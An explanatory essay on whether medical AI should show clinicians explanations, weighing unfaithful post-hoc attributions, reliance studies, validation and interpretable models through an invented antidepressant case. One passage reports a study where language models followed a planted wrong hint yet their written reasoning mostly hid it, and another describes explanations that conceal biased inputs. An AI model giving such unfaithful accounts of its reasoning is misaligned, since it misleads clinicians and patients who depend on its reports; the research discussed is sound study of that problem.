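# Misleading Explanations in Medical AI: Trust in Biased Models and Wrong Treatment Advice

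## What an AI explanation is and how it can mislead

Medical AI systems take patient data, such as blood tests, scans or doctors' notes, and return an output, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommended drug. Many also return an explanation of why the system gave that output. People usually hope that explanations will help clinicians accept good advice and catch bad advice. But an explanation can sound right while misstating what the model did, and it can make a wrong or racially biased output seem justified. Researchers disagree about whether clinicians should see such explanations at all.

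Take an invented case. A 52-year-old woman sees her doctor about depression, five weeks after a heart attack. The clinic's software recommends citalopram, a common antidepressant, and lists four reasons: her age, her marked anxiety, the failure of an earlier drug from a different class, and the absence of other psychiatric medicines. A doctor might well give the same four. The heart attack is not on the list, and it should have ruled the drug out, or nearly. Citalopram can disturb the heart's electrical cycle and set off an abnormal rhythm that is sometimes fatal, and the US drug regulator, the FDA (2012), recommends against it after a recent heart attack. (The case resembles one that Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, put to clinicians, with a different drug and a different heart condition.)

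### Kinds of explanation

The software's list is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to the output. Anxiety might get +0.3, age +0.1 and the heart attack zero. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to compute such scores. One is to change the inputs and record how the output changes. Another, used by the popular method LIME, is to build a much simpler model that matches the original for patients similar to this one, and take the scores from the simpler model.

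For images, the equivalent is a heat map, which colours the regions that influenced the output. If the software had analysed the woman's chest X-ray, the doctor would see patches of red and yellow over it. A system can also show similar past cases, such as three patients of about her age, with similar symptoms, who did well on citalopram. Or it can produce a written rationale in ordinary prose. Most written rationales come from large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. Some rationales include links to guidelines or papers.

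Most of these are post-hoc explanations, which a separate step produces after the model's output. The model itself is opaque (a "black box"), meaning that people cannot follow its path from input to output by inspecting it. An interpretable model needs no separate step to explain it. Suppose the clinic instead used a score sheet that gave two points for marked anxiety, one for a failed earlier drug, and minus five for a heart attack in the past three months, and recommended citalopram for anyone with two points or more. The sheet itself would be the model, so if its designers had forgotten the line about heart attacks, the doctor could see that it was missing. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for building interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg,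 2020) points out that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to test, and that researchers had applied the label to at least one popular technique that later work cast doubt on.

### Plausible and faithful

The doctor can tell at once whether the four reasons are plausible, meaning that they seem reasonable to her, but she cannot tell by looking whether they are faithful, meaning that they state what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is. An explanation can be convincing even if it is unfaithful or the model is wrong.

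An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a deliberately silly system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, but users who trust the output more when meaningful words are highlighted will make better decisions. Showing that an explanation is unfaithful therefore does not show that doctors would be better off without it.

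Fidelity, one measurable aspect of faithfulness, is the share of cases in which an explanation, used as a rule, gives the same output as the model. If the explanation amounts to "citalopram for anxious patients under 60", and that rule agrees with the software on 900 of 1,000 patients, its fidelity is 90%. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, write this as 1 − L(E, B), where L is the average rate of disagreement between the explanation E and the black box B. Rudin finds 90% unimpressive. At that level, the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, and a doctor cannot tell whether her patient is among them.

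An explanation with perfect fidelity can still give a false reason. Suppose that in the clinic's records everyone over 65 has one insurer and everyone younger has another. The software picks the drug by insurer, but the explanation gives age as the reason. The two agree on every patient, so fidelity is 100% even though the stated reason is false. Age is a proxy for the insurer, meaning an input that carries information about another. If the software used race instead of insurer, and race tracked age in the same way, the explanation would conceal a racial bias. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity while leaving out precisely the inputs that would make a user reject the model.

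They call an explanation misleading when it leads the reader to trust a model that does not deserve trust, or to distrust one that does. The definition extends naturally from whole models to single outputs, such as the recommendation of citalopram. An odd-looking explanation that makes a doctor distrust a sound recommendation is therefore misleading too.

### Three ways to mislead

An explanation can misstate the model's reasons. Suppose the software is a language model and the woman's referral letter included the words "consider citalopram?". The model follows that suggestion, but its explanation cites anxiety and the failed earlier drug instead. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation by giving three commercial language models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) 100 exam-style medical questions, with an added hint that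 named a wrong option as correct. The models chose the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it about half the time, though Claude gave the wrong answer about as often as the others.

In the same study, the researchers also blanked out, one at a time, the parts of the question that the model's reasoning steps relied on, and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions, and found that 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited made a difference when removed.

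These removal figures are weaker evidence than they look. If a question describes both crushing chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing, a good doctor uses both but would give the same answer if either were deleted. This could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). They suspect shortcuts, but easy questions may contain more clues than anyone needs. The hint experiment is more convincing because the experimenters know what changed the answer. Neither study examines the models' internal computation, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, found no clinical work that compared a model's internal computation with its written reasoning.

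A faithful explanation can also mislead a reader who mistakes a description of the model for a medical claim. Suppose the software actually predicts whether a patient will still be taking the drug in three months (Jacobs and colleagues attached scores of that kind to their recommendations). This time the attribution includes the heart attack, and counts it in favour of citalopram. That describes the model accurately, because heart patients have frequent check-ups and tend to keep up their prescriptions. But the doctor takes it to mean that the drug suits people with damaged hearts.

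Heat maps can lead to a similar mistake. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" and the map of evidence for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such a map shows which region influenced the model's output but not what the model detected there, yet a radiologist who sees colour over a shadow on the lung will naturally suppose that the model has recognised the shadow. Technical training does not seem to protect much against such mistakes. Data scientists often over-trust and misuse explanation tools, according to work by Kaur and colleagues cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026).

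Finally, an explanation can be faithful and correctly understood but irrelevant to the decision. The software weighed the patient's age, anxiety and other factors exactly as listed, and the doctor understands the list, but she still does not know whether citalopram is safe for this patient. For that she would need something else, such as the regulator's warning. Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. For example, checking a claim that a maze has a way out is laborious, but it takes seconds if the path is drawn in.

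Fok tabulated 29 experimental comparisons. People with an explained AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone, in a way that could be attributed to the explanation, only in the five comparisons where they could use the explanation to check the answer. The comparisons were sorted into checkable and uncheckable after the results were out, so the table supports the theory that explanations help when they allow a check, without really testing it. The theory is not encouraging for medicine, because Fok counts medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations do not allow a check.

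### Measuring reliance

If the doctor prescribes the citalopram, that is over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. Turning down a suitable drug that the software had recommended would be under-reliance, or rejecting the AI when it is right. Final decisions alone don't reliably show either, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake unaided. To address this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide before and after seeing the advice, and count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ.

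Schemmer and colleagues use two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial errors that she corrects when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of her initially correct answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%.

Some invented numbers show why it takes two. A doctor decides 100 cases. In 70 of them she and the software agree from the start, rightly in 65 and wrongly in 5, and she leaves those answers alone. In 20 she starts out wrong and the software is right. In the remaining 10 she starts out right and the software is wrong. Suppose she does this once with the output alone and once with an explanation added:

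| | Output alone | Output with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial errors corrected when the AI is right (of 20) | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) |
| Correct answers kept when the AI is wrong (of 10) | 6 (60%) | 3 (30%) |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 85 | 86 |

With the explanation, total accuracy improves slightly, but over-reliance rises from four cases to seven. The software alone would have scored 85. The doctor and software together score just above either one alone when the explanation is shown, which meets the performance standard Schemmer and colleagues set for "appropriate reliance". With the output alone, they only match the software. Whether a hospital should want that trade depends on what the seven errors were, because persuading a doctor to prescribe a drug that endangers the heart is much worse than leaving her with a safe drug that was second best.

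Experiments also show that explanations can help people correct their errors and lead them to abandon correct answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar past cases corrected more of their errors than people who saw feature attributions, but kept fewer of their correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are very imprecise (somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9% for the gain, and between 1.0% and 24.6% for the loss). In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), 46 physicians worked with a language model that cites its sources. They corrected 64.3% of their errors when the model was right and kept 64.6% of their correct answers when it was wrong, both well short of the ideal.

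### What withholding can mean

A hospital that decides its software's explanations are unreliable can respond in several ways, and people call all of them "withholding." Used without qualification, the word means hiding the explanation from the clinician but leaving the output, so that the doctor sees only "citalopram."

Explanations can be reserved for auditors, the engineers and safety staff who look for faults across many patients. An auditor who notices that heart disease never appears in the attributions has learned something important about the model, even if no single list of attributions would have helped a doctor with a patient. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that most explanations in use at the organisations it studied already went to engineers debugging the model, not to the people the model affected.

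The hospital can also withhold both the output and the explanation, and let the doctor choose the drug unaided. That decision is mostly a judgement about the model, and it can be tested by comparing doctors who have the software with doctors who do not. Hiding only the explanation calls for a different comparison, in which both groups see the same output and one group also sees the reasons. An experiment in which explained advice beats no advice does not show that the explanation helps, since the advice alone may account for the improvement.

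It is not obvious in advance whether an unreliable explanation makes decisions better or worse than the output alone would. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, notes that explanations which oversimplify or misportray a model's decisions can lead to over-reliance or under-reliance. Four sensible reasons might reassure the doctor into prescribing citalopram. Or she might notice that the heart attack is missing from the list, which the drug's name alone would not have revealed.

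## The case against explaining opaque models

Two groups of researchers think the doctor with the citalopram recommendation might decide better without the four reasons. They consider post-hoc explanations of opaque models too unreliable to guide a decision about one patient. One group would keep the opaque model, withhold the explanation, and focus on validation, which means measuring the model's accuracy on patients whose records were not used to train it. The other group would replace the opaque model with an interpretable one.

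### Why one patient's explanation is hard to trust

Some post-hoc explanations come from a second, simpler model, such as a short formula. Developers fit this model to the opaque model's outputs rather than to patient outcomes, as Babic, Gerke and colleagues explain in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). The clinic would still take its recommendations from the opaque model, because the simpler one is usually less accurate.

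Rudin argues that the formula can never match the original model everywhere, because if it did, the clinic could use the formula instead. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) present the same idea as a dilemma in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*: either the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful.

This argument works only against a formula meant to represent the whole model. An explanation can leave out a great deal and still be true. For example, "The heart attack made no difference to this recommendation" is much simpler than the software, but it could be exactly right. So the critics also need evidence that the explanations people actually use are often wrong.

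For heat maps, much of that evidence is several years old. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a 2018 test in which researchers compared the maps for a trained network with those for an untrained one with random weights. They also compared maps for a normally trained network with those for one trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "piano". Maps that described what a network had learned should have changed a lot in both comparisons, but they often hardly changed. Another team got similar results with medical images in 2021.

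In 2022, Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. That result is hard to interpret, because a map can miss the diseased area either by misrepresenting the model or by accurately showing that the model relied on something else. Methods have changed since then, but the complaints are much the same. A review of cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), still lists instability, limited fidelity and too little clinical testing among the failings of post-hoc methods.

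In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) think current methods are unlikely to bring any of the benefits people hope for when a doctor is deciding about one patient: clinicians' trust, transparent decisions and less bias. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the objection in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Users often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible for the case in front of them, so they fall back on unsupported intuition.

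If the software gives anxiety a score of +0.3, the doctor does not know whether +0.1 would have been a warning sign, even if anxiety is a good reason to prescribe citalopram.

Babic and colleagues add that explanations can be unstable. A tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels of an image, can produce a quite different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. If a nurse corrected the woman's weight by half a kilo, the software might still recommend citalopram but list her sleep and age as the main reasons instead of her anxiety. A doctor who saw both lists would rightly question them, but in practice she sees only one, which looks fine.

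Babic and colleagues say that the list gives her "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the model works. They expect readers to make matters worse by turning the listed factors into a story that fits what they already believe. They also doubt that explanations help to assign blame after a mistake. If the woman collapsed, the four listed reasons could mislead an investigator who started from them. Many systems also chain several opaque components, so the investigator might have to piece together several partial explanations.

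Cinà and colleagues think the patient-level objection applies mainly to images, where a doctor cannot know what the model detected under the coloured patch. An entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning. If the explanation shows that the software treated a worrying lab result as harmless, the doctor has a reason to distrust the output.

This reply is good and fits the missing heart attack well. But it depends on the explanation being faithful about that one input. An unfaithful list could omit the heart attack even though the software had weighed it heavily, and the doctor might then reject a sound recommendation. It could also include the heart attack when the software had ignored it, which would be worse.

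### Withhold and validate

Ghassemi and colleagues want thorough internal and external validation instead of explanations, since neither kind of validation requires anyone to know how the model works. For internal validation, developers set aside some patients from the original source, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the patients they set aside. For external validation, they repeat the count on patients from elsewhere, such as another hospital with different scanners and a different mix of people.

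Babic and colleagues go further and ask for clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, because a model's accuracy on stored records does not show how well doctors will do with it. They note that the FDA had cleared most medical AI through a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without any trial. Their proposal would therefore have required more evidence from manufacturers than the FDA did, even though it dropped the demand for explanations.

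They also suggest letting people rerun the model with different inputs. The doctor could delete the heart attack from the record and run the software again. If it recommended citalopram with the same confidence both times, she would know that this entry had made no difference, without relying on a second model to explain the first. The test can mislead her, because the record may also list a beta-blocker and a cardiology appointment, from which the software could in effect infer the heart attack. She also has to think of the heart attack before she can run the test, and by then she may not need the software to remind her of it.

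In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a profile of her research, Ghassemi argues for keeping explanations as a way to audit models for flaws and bias. Doctors, in her view, instead need transparency about when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs.

An explanation that is too unreliable for a doctor can still be useful to an auditor. An auditor can look at thousands of explanations together, so a few wrong ones matter less, and can treat any pattern as a lead to follow up. Grote cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Many of them relied on text printed on the image or on the position of the patient's shoulders. An auditor who noticed that heat maps highlighted the corner where the text is printed could cover the text and measure how far accuracy fell. If the maps were misleading,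 the auditor would lose a few hours, whereas a doctor, who usually has no time to run such a test, could give the wrong treatment.

The call to replace explanation with checking has broadened since 2021. Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty researchers that includes Ghassemi, propose that the field stop trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations and verify systems instead. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, under agreed protocols, and certify it if it passes. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can be based on a record of good performance even if nobody understands the system. They exempt interpretable models from their criticism and accept that explanation tools help engineers debug.

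Their main empirical evidence is a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which offered shallow explanations with little or no interaction. That is a reasonable criticism of those systems, but it doesn't show that users would have decided better with no explanation. Verification is also a practical problem in medicine, where the right answer may not be known for years. Experts can quickly check whether a model found a fracture, but not whether it picked the best antidepressant, because they never learn how the patient would have done on the others.

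Cinà and colleagues object that choosing between validation and explanation is a false choice, because hospitals should validate every model thoroughly, whether or not it comes with explanations. They are right that validation cannot settle whether to provide explanations. A hospital that knows its software is right 92% of the time still has to decide whether to show the four reasons. But validation can remove one argument for explanations, that doctors have no other grounds for relying on a model. Babic and Cohen extend the case to the law in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, arguing that current kinds of explanation often fail the conditions that would justify a legal duty to provide them.

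### How far the drug analogy goes

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. In Grote's account, the philosopher Alex John London drew on this in 2019 to argue that opacity is no objection to a model that has been properly tested. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy, and AI models pick up associations that may not be causal, so causal explanations of why an output makes sense will often mislead. Medicine deals with the same problem in drugs by running randomised trials, and London would hold AI to the same standard.

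The history of medicine gives this argument some support, because doctors and researchers have believed plausible explanations that only trials showed to be wrong. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because their theory of how the disease spread implied that this would prevent its return. Trials eventually disproved the theory. Researchers also had plausible reasons to think that beta-carotene supplements would protect people from lung cancer, but in a large trial of people at high risk, those who took the supplements got more lung cancer, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

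Babic and colleagues use the same analogy to answer the worry about trust. Many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. They rely on FDA approval and ongoing scrutiny by other experts, and Babic and colleagues think doctors could rely on medical AI in the same way.

But a trial result is an average. Suppose a trial of the citalopram software covers 1,000 patients, and the software picks a suitable drug for 900 of the 950 with healthy hearts and 20 of the 50 with heart disease. It is right for 92% of patients overall, but for only 40% of those with heart disease. A cardiology clinic that bought it because of the 92% figure would find it much less accurate than expected.

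The overall figure of 92% does not reveal the problem. Researchers can find it by breaking the result down, but only if they recorded which patients had heart disease. Some groups are too small for any breakdown to help. If five of the 1,000 patients had a heart attack in the past few weeks, the software could be wrong about all five and its score would drop by only half a percentage point.

Drug trials have this weakness too. Citalopram had been on the American market for over a decade before the FDA warned about its effect on heart rhythm. But Grote argues that the weakness is worse for AI. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups, people often assume that the drug's effect will carry over to ordinary practice, though philosophers of science dispute how far it does. A model's accuracy may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city, which may use different cameras,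 label its data differently or treat different patients. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

Cinà and colleagues suggest that an AI system may be less like a pill than like an X-ray machine, which only trained people are allowed to operate because they have to know how it can go wrong. They add that trials are slow and expensive, and often recruit unrepresentative patients. An explanation that exposes a clinically absurd model could save the cost of testing it.

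The citalopram warning suggests another limit to the analogy. Doctors know roughly how the drug disturbs the heart, so they can work out that it is also risky for patients who have low potassium or take another drug with the same effect, without waiting for a trial of each combination. Medicine manages quite well without knowing why a drug works, but it benefits a lot from knowing how the drug does harm. Comparable knowledge about an AI model would be valuable for the same reason, but critics argue that post-hoc explanations don't provide it reliably.

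### Use a model that people can read

Rudin accepts the criticism of post-hoc explanations but concludes instead that if a decision is important enough to need reasons, those reasons should be the calculation that produced the output. The standard medical example comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who studied models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it also ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients.

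Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and that 20% of those with asthma would die on an ordinary ward but only 5% die with intensive care. For patients with asthma, the records contain only the 5%. A model trained on these records will predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, which is correct under current care. But if the hospital used that prediction to decide who could safely go home, it would send home people whose risk without intensive care was 20%.

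An interpretable model of the same data might be a score sheet like this one (also invented), in which more points mean a higher risk of death:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 75 | +3 |
| Low blood pressure | +2 |
| Confusion | +2 |
| Asthma | −2 |

Any chest physician who reads the last line will object to it, even if she knows no statistics. Once she has explained the problem, the designers can change the −2 by hand. Caruana and colleagues preferred readable models for this reason. In a neural network the same association is spread over many weights, so nobody can simply find it and remove it.

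As defenders of validation can point out, the model was fine and the error was the hospital's plan to use it for the wrong purpose. But the usual tests would not have revealed that error. In the records that developers set aside for testing, the asthma patients had also gone to intensive care, so the test would have confirmed that asthma predicts survival. External validation would have confirmed it again at any hospital with the same policy. A trial in which the model decided who went home would have exposed the error, but possibly through the deaths of people with asthma. This is the best argument for using readable models rather than relying on validation alone.

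The example has limits. The physician objects to the asthma line because she already knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the sheet contained a misleading line about a condition whose effect on pneumonia was poorly understood, she might accept it or even take it for a discovery. A post-hoc explanation might also have revealed the asthma problem, at least to an auditor who looked at many patients. Rudin concedes this about a similar case, in which a network that read chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable" on the film, a sign of the type of machine. Rudin thinks either an interpretable model or an explained one would have revealed that problem.

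Rudin also points out that people who use a risk score often have information that isn't in the database. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. Judges are supposed to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, which is hard if they don't know what the score already includes. A doctor has the same difficulty if they can't tell whether the citalopram software has already counted the heart attack.

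### What readability costs

Rudin disputes the usual objection to interpretable models, that they are less accurate. She calls this general trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful entries, such as age, diagnoses and lab results. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results and correct the data brought much larger gains. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already use.

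Rudin offers a theoretical reason why this might be common. A finite set of patient records rarely singles out one best model. Usually many quite different models do almost equally well, and Rudin calls them the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This argument is suggestive but not a proof. The existence of so many good models also makes it risky to draw conclusions about disease from whichever one performs best. If fifty score sheets fit the records equally well and only some of them include blood pressure, the points on any one sheet accurately show how it calculates risk, but we may learn little from them about why patients die.

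Finding a simple and accurate model takes work. One approach that Rudin describes is to search for the model *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (size of *f*)

where size can be the number of rules, and λ sets the price of each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

In medicine, the preference for short models can exclude an important safety rule. Among 1,000 patients, a new rule would have to correct at least ten errors to be included. If only five of them had a recent heart attack, the rule "no citalopram after a recent heart attack" could correct five at most, so the search would leave it out, even though those five errors might be fatal. The designers could fix this by counting dangerous errors more heavily or by adding the rule themselves. A doctor who read the finished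 model could also notice that the rule was missing.

Rudin's position is harder to defend for medical images. Grote, who ends up favouring interpretable models, points out that the breakthrough studies in which AI matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning, which relies on large, opaque neural networks. He doubts that a decision tree or a regression formula could replace these networks, and sees more promise in hybrids that build a readable component into a deep network.

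Grote's main example is a model that Barnett and colleagues built in 2021 to tell malignant from benign breast lesions on mammograms. It compares parts of the image with typical examples from its training, much as a radiologist might compare the edges of two lumps. The study measured performance as the chance of rating a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one. Radiologists scored 0.91, and the model scored about 0.07 lower. Grote notes that it was unclear how an unrestricted deep network would have done on the same task, so the study doesn't show how much making the model readable reduced its accuracy.

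Grote also asks how much the two kinds of model differ. In the mammogram model, the component that highlights regions sits in the last layers of the network. Its highlights may be more faithful than those of a heat map added afterwards, since the output passes through that component, but Grote thinks researchers still have to show this. Simple models can also become unreadable once they are large enough. And where medical knowledge is limited, experts may not be able to tell which lines of a score sheet are mistakes.

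He still prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals to one that does very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. He adds that some of the apparent advantage of the most powerful models comes from tuning them too closely to the datasets researchers use to compare them. He accepts that his argument is empirical and that better opaque models could overturn it.

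Babic and colleagues would choose a model according to the type of decision. For detecting an abnormal heart rhythm, they would use the more accurate model even if it is opaque. For deciding which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, they would use an interpretable model even if it is less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance. Rudin suggests a broader rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since people could then compare accuracy for each product instead of arguing about it in general.

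A readable model could be worth using even if it were less accurate than an opaque one, if doctors caught more of its mistakes. Suppose the opaque model is right for 940 patients in 1,000 and the readable one for 920. If doctors corrected 30 more errors with the readable model than with the opaque one, and rejected no more correct outputs, ten more patients would get the right decision.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a version of that assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a study that Ghassemi cites against transparency for its own sake. They asked lay people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help and showed only some of them its formula. Those who saw the formula were less likely to notice when the model made an obvious mistake. Grote attributes this to information overload. Pricing apartments is very different from treating pneumonia, though,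 and a physician can check a strange output against far more knowledge than a lay person has about property.

Still, the finding weakens the case for showing readable weights to a busy doctor, but not the case for having specialists check the pneumonia sheet line by line before anyone uses it, when they have time to ask why asthma scores −2. A hospital could then show the doctor on the ward only the total.

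## The case for giving an explanation

A doctor who sees only a total, or only the word "citalopram", has little information to help her when she disagrees with it. Suppose she had meant to prescribe sertraline, often the preferred antidepressant after a heart attack. She can accept the software's recommendation or overrule it, but she cannot find out the reason for it. Supporters of explanation think that both she and her patient should be able to.

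### Settling disagreements

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that thorough validation is necessary but always leaves some errors. Random errors come from noise and recording mistakes in medical data. Systematic errors come from bias, for instance when developers train a model on patients unlike those it will be used for. So a doctor using even a well-tested model will eventually get a recommendation that seems wrong to her. Either she or the software may be mistaken. If she can see which factors produced the recommendation, she can judge whether they make clinical sense.

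Amann and colleagues expect this to work mostly for systematic errors. For example, if very few patients in the training records had heart disease, the software may give a heart attack a weight near zero for every patient who has had one. A faithful list would show this weight, and the doctor could object and report it to the developers. But suppose 100 patients have identical records and citalopram helps 70 of them. The software recommends the drug to all 100 for the same reasons, and those reasons don't show which 30 it won't help.

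Amann and colleagues compare AI with a laboratory test. Doctors know the chemistry behind a potassium test, but nobody can explain why a particular sample gave the reading it did. AI software can offer both general and individual explanations, by ranking the inputs that matter overall and listing those that mattered for a particular patient. They think the general ranking is enough for some uses, but doctors will usually need the individual list as well when the risk is higher.

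The comparison also supports the other side, since doctors rely on potassium results every day without an explanation for each one. Amann and colleagues ask more of AI because more explanation is available. They argue that developers who can identify at least the main features behind an output have a *prima facie* duty to do so, and that good performance is enough on its own only where no explanation is possible. This assumes that the available explanations are accurate enough to be worth having, which the critics deny.

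Without an explanation, a doctor also has no good way to decide when to defer to the software. Amann and colleagues, citing earlier work by Grote, worry that she will follow it just to protect herself from blame. They concede that physicians rarely have time to analyse closely why they disagree with a system. They see this as a reason to give doctors more than a bare output, but it also gives reason to doubt that a busy doctor will examine the explanation carefully.

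A false reason can settle a disagreement as firmly as a true one. If the list wrongly included the heart attack among the factors the software had weighed, the doctor might drop the sertraline. Suppose she and the software disagree about 100 patients, and the software is right about 60 and she is right about 40. If she always deferred to the software, 60 patients would get the right drug. If she let the explanation decide each case, she would do better only if it pointed her to the right side more than 60 times. Amann and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis, not an experiment, so they have no figure to replace this hypothetical threshold.

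### Consent and contest

Patients also need reasons, because they have to agree to the treatment. Amann and colleagues compare AI advice with an MRI scan. A patient need not know the physics of the scan, but somebody has to tell her the core principles and the risks. They think a doctor should at least be able to describe what the software takes in, what it puts out, and how it learned from examples. They acknowledge that ethicists disagree on whether consent requires telling patients that an opaque model was involved. But a patient who found out afterwards might well ask for an explanation that her doctor could not give.

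Another concern is whose values the model reflects. A cancer model designed to maximise survival may recommend another round of chemotherapy to a woman who cares more about having less pain. Unless somebody tells her the model's goal, she can't know that it differs from hers. This is a strong point, but it doesn't require explaining her particular output. The hospital could tell every patient what the model is designed to achieve and still withhold the list of factors.

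Their suggestion that explainable software could serve as a conversation aid is riskier. The software would show a patient how her predicted risk changes under different treatments or habits. To do this, the model has to capture cause and effect, which the pneumonia score sheet, with its −2 for asthma, did not. A patient who tried out changes on such a model could get terrible advice even if the answer accurately reflected how the model works.

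In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) take the patient's side and conclude that current notions of explainability do not serve her well. They use the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation has to remove the particular puzzlement of the person who asked. "All men are mortal" does not help an adult who wants to know why Jones died. Likewise, a patient who asks why her ultrasound scan used contrast may be told how contrast reflects sound waves, when she wanted to know what disease the doctor suspected and whether there were side effects.

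Ploug and Holm then list questions that patients could reasonably ask about AI advice: how good the AI is, why the doctor followed it, who developed it and whether they have a conflict of interest, whether it is racially biased, and why a neighbour with the same symptoms was told something else by her doctor. Patients could answer hardly any of these questions from a feature attribution.

They trace such questions to uncertainty, surprise and suspicion. An uncertain patient needs to know how accurate the advice is and why her doctor relied on it. A surprised patient needs to know why she has this disease and not the one she expected. Doctors can usually tell her, because they reach a diagnosis by comparing it with alternatives. Most AI systems work upwards from the data to a classification, and even those that give reasons for the result often give none for rejecting the alternatives. A suspicious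 patient may need to know how the company built and tested the product, or she may think the result is wrong and want to contest it, perhaps by getting a second opinion.

Ploug and Holm are too hard on current methods when they describe most of them as explaining a system in general and not a single case. LIME and similar methods are routinely used to score the inputs behind one patient's result. Their main argument doesn't depend on this, because a list of scores for one patient still leaves out the alternatives and the doctor's own thinking. A more serious limitation is that they worked out the questions by reflection rather than collecting them from patients. They expect many patients, perhaps most, to ask nothing and accept what the doctor proposes.

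They also argue that an explanation will rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a result, since she usually objects to something about her own case. But they mention an exception, in which a patient hears that a certain test result matters a great deal for the diagnosis and knows that she never had the test. An accurate list of inputs then gives her something definite to object to.

An inaccurate list of reasons could waste a patient's effort. Suppose the woman with depression is told that the software chose citalopram because of her anxiety, when it actually based the choice on her insurer. She disputes the anxiety score and gets it corrected, but the recommendation stays the same. Her consent also has no better basis, because she agreed for a reason that played no part in the software's choice. She might have been better off knowing that nobody could tell her why the software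 chose the drug, because then she could have asked for the doctor's own reasons.

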